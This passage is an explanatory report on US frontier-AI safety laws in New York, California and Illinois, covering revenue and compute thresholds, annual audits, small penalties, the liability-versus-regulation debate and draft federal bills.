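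New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, set its threshold at $100 million of spending on computing to train frontier models. Later amendments brought it close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, and that its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) confirms the Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold.

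Lawmakers have good reasons to start with these companies, which train the most capable models. Even they couldn't pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. A startup could also hardly afford the fixed costs of audits. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A startup that raises $2 billion and trains a powerful model before selling anything has no revenue, so the main duties don't apply to it. New York's original threshold would have covered it. Character.AI's revenue was also far below the revenue threshold.

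Any fixed threshold will become less useful as the technology changes. Friedman warns that new designs may give smaller models dangerous capabilities, and those models would then escape the audits. Lawmakers could reduce the gap by extending the audits to any model that shows dangerous abilities in testing, whatever its developer's size, but someone would first have to test the small developers' models.

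Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement begins in 2028. Liability can discourage a developer from looking for problems, because the results might help a claimant, but an audit requires the developer to let someone look anyway.

The penalties are small. Latham & Watkins (2026) put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. The threat of bad publicity may matter more, and injured people could try to use a company's failure to follow its safety plan as evidence of negligence.

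In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed AI regulation might be premature and that tort law was a better starting point. The 2026 article calls for urgent regulation because dangerous capabilities are now emerging while safety is still poorly understood. It argues that developers should have to investigate their risks and that government officials or independent experts should have the power to check that they do.

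The Trump administration still prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports this approach. It also reports that legal experts doubt current law is strong enough to handle AI agents and say there are few precedents on who pays.

Members of Congress have drafted federal rules for large developers. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, would require them to follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The Senate draft that Stan describes would let the federal government block unsafe models. No state law provides for this, and an award of damages could not achieve it.
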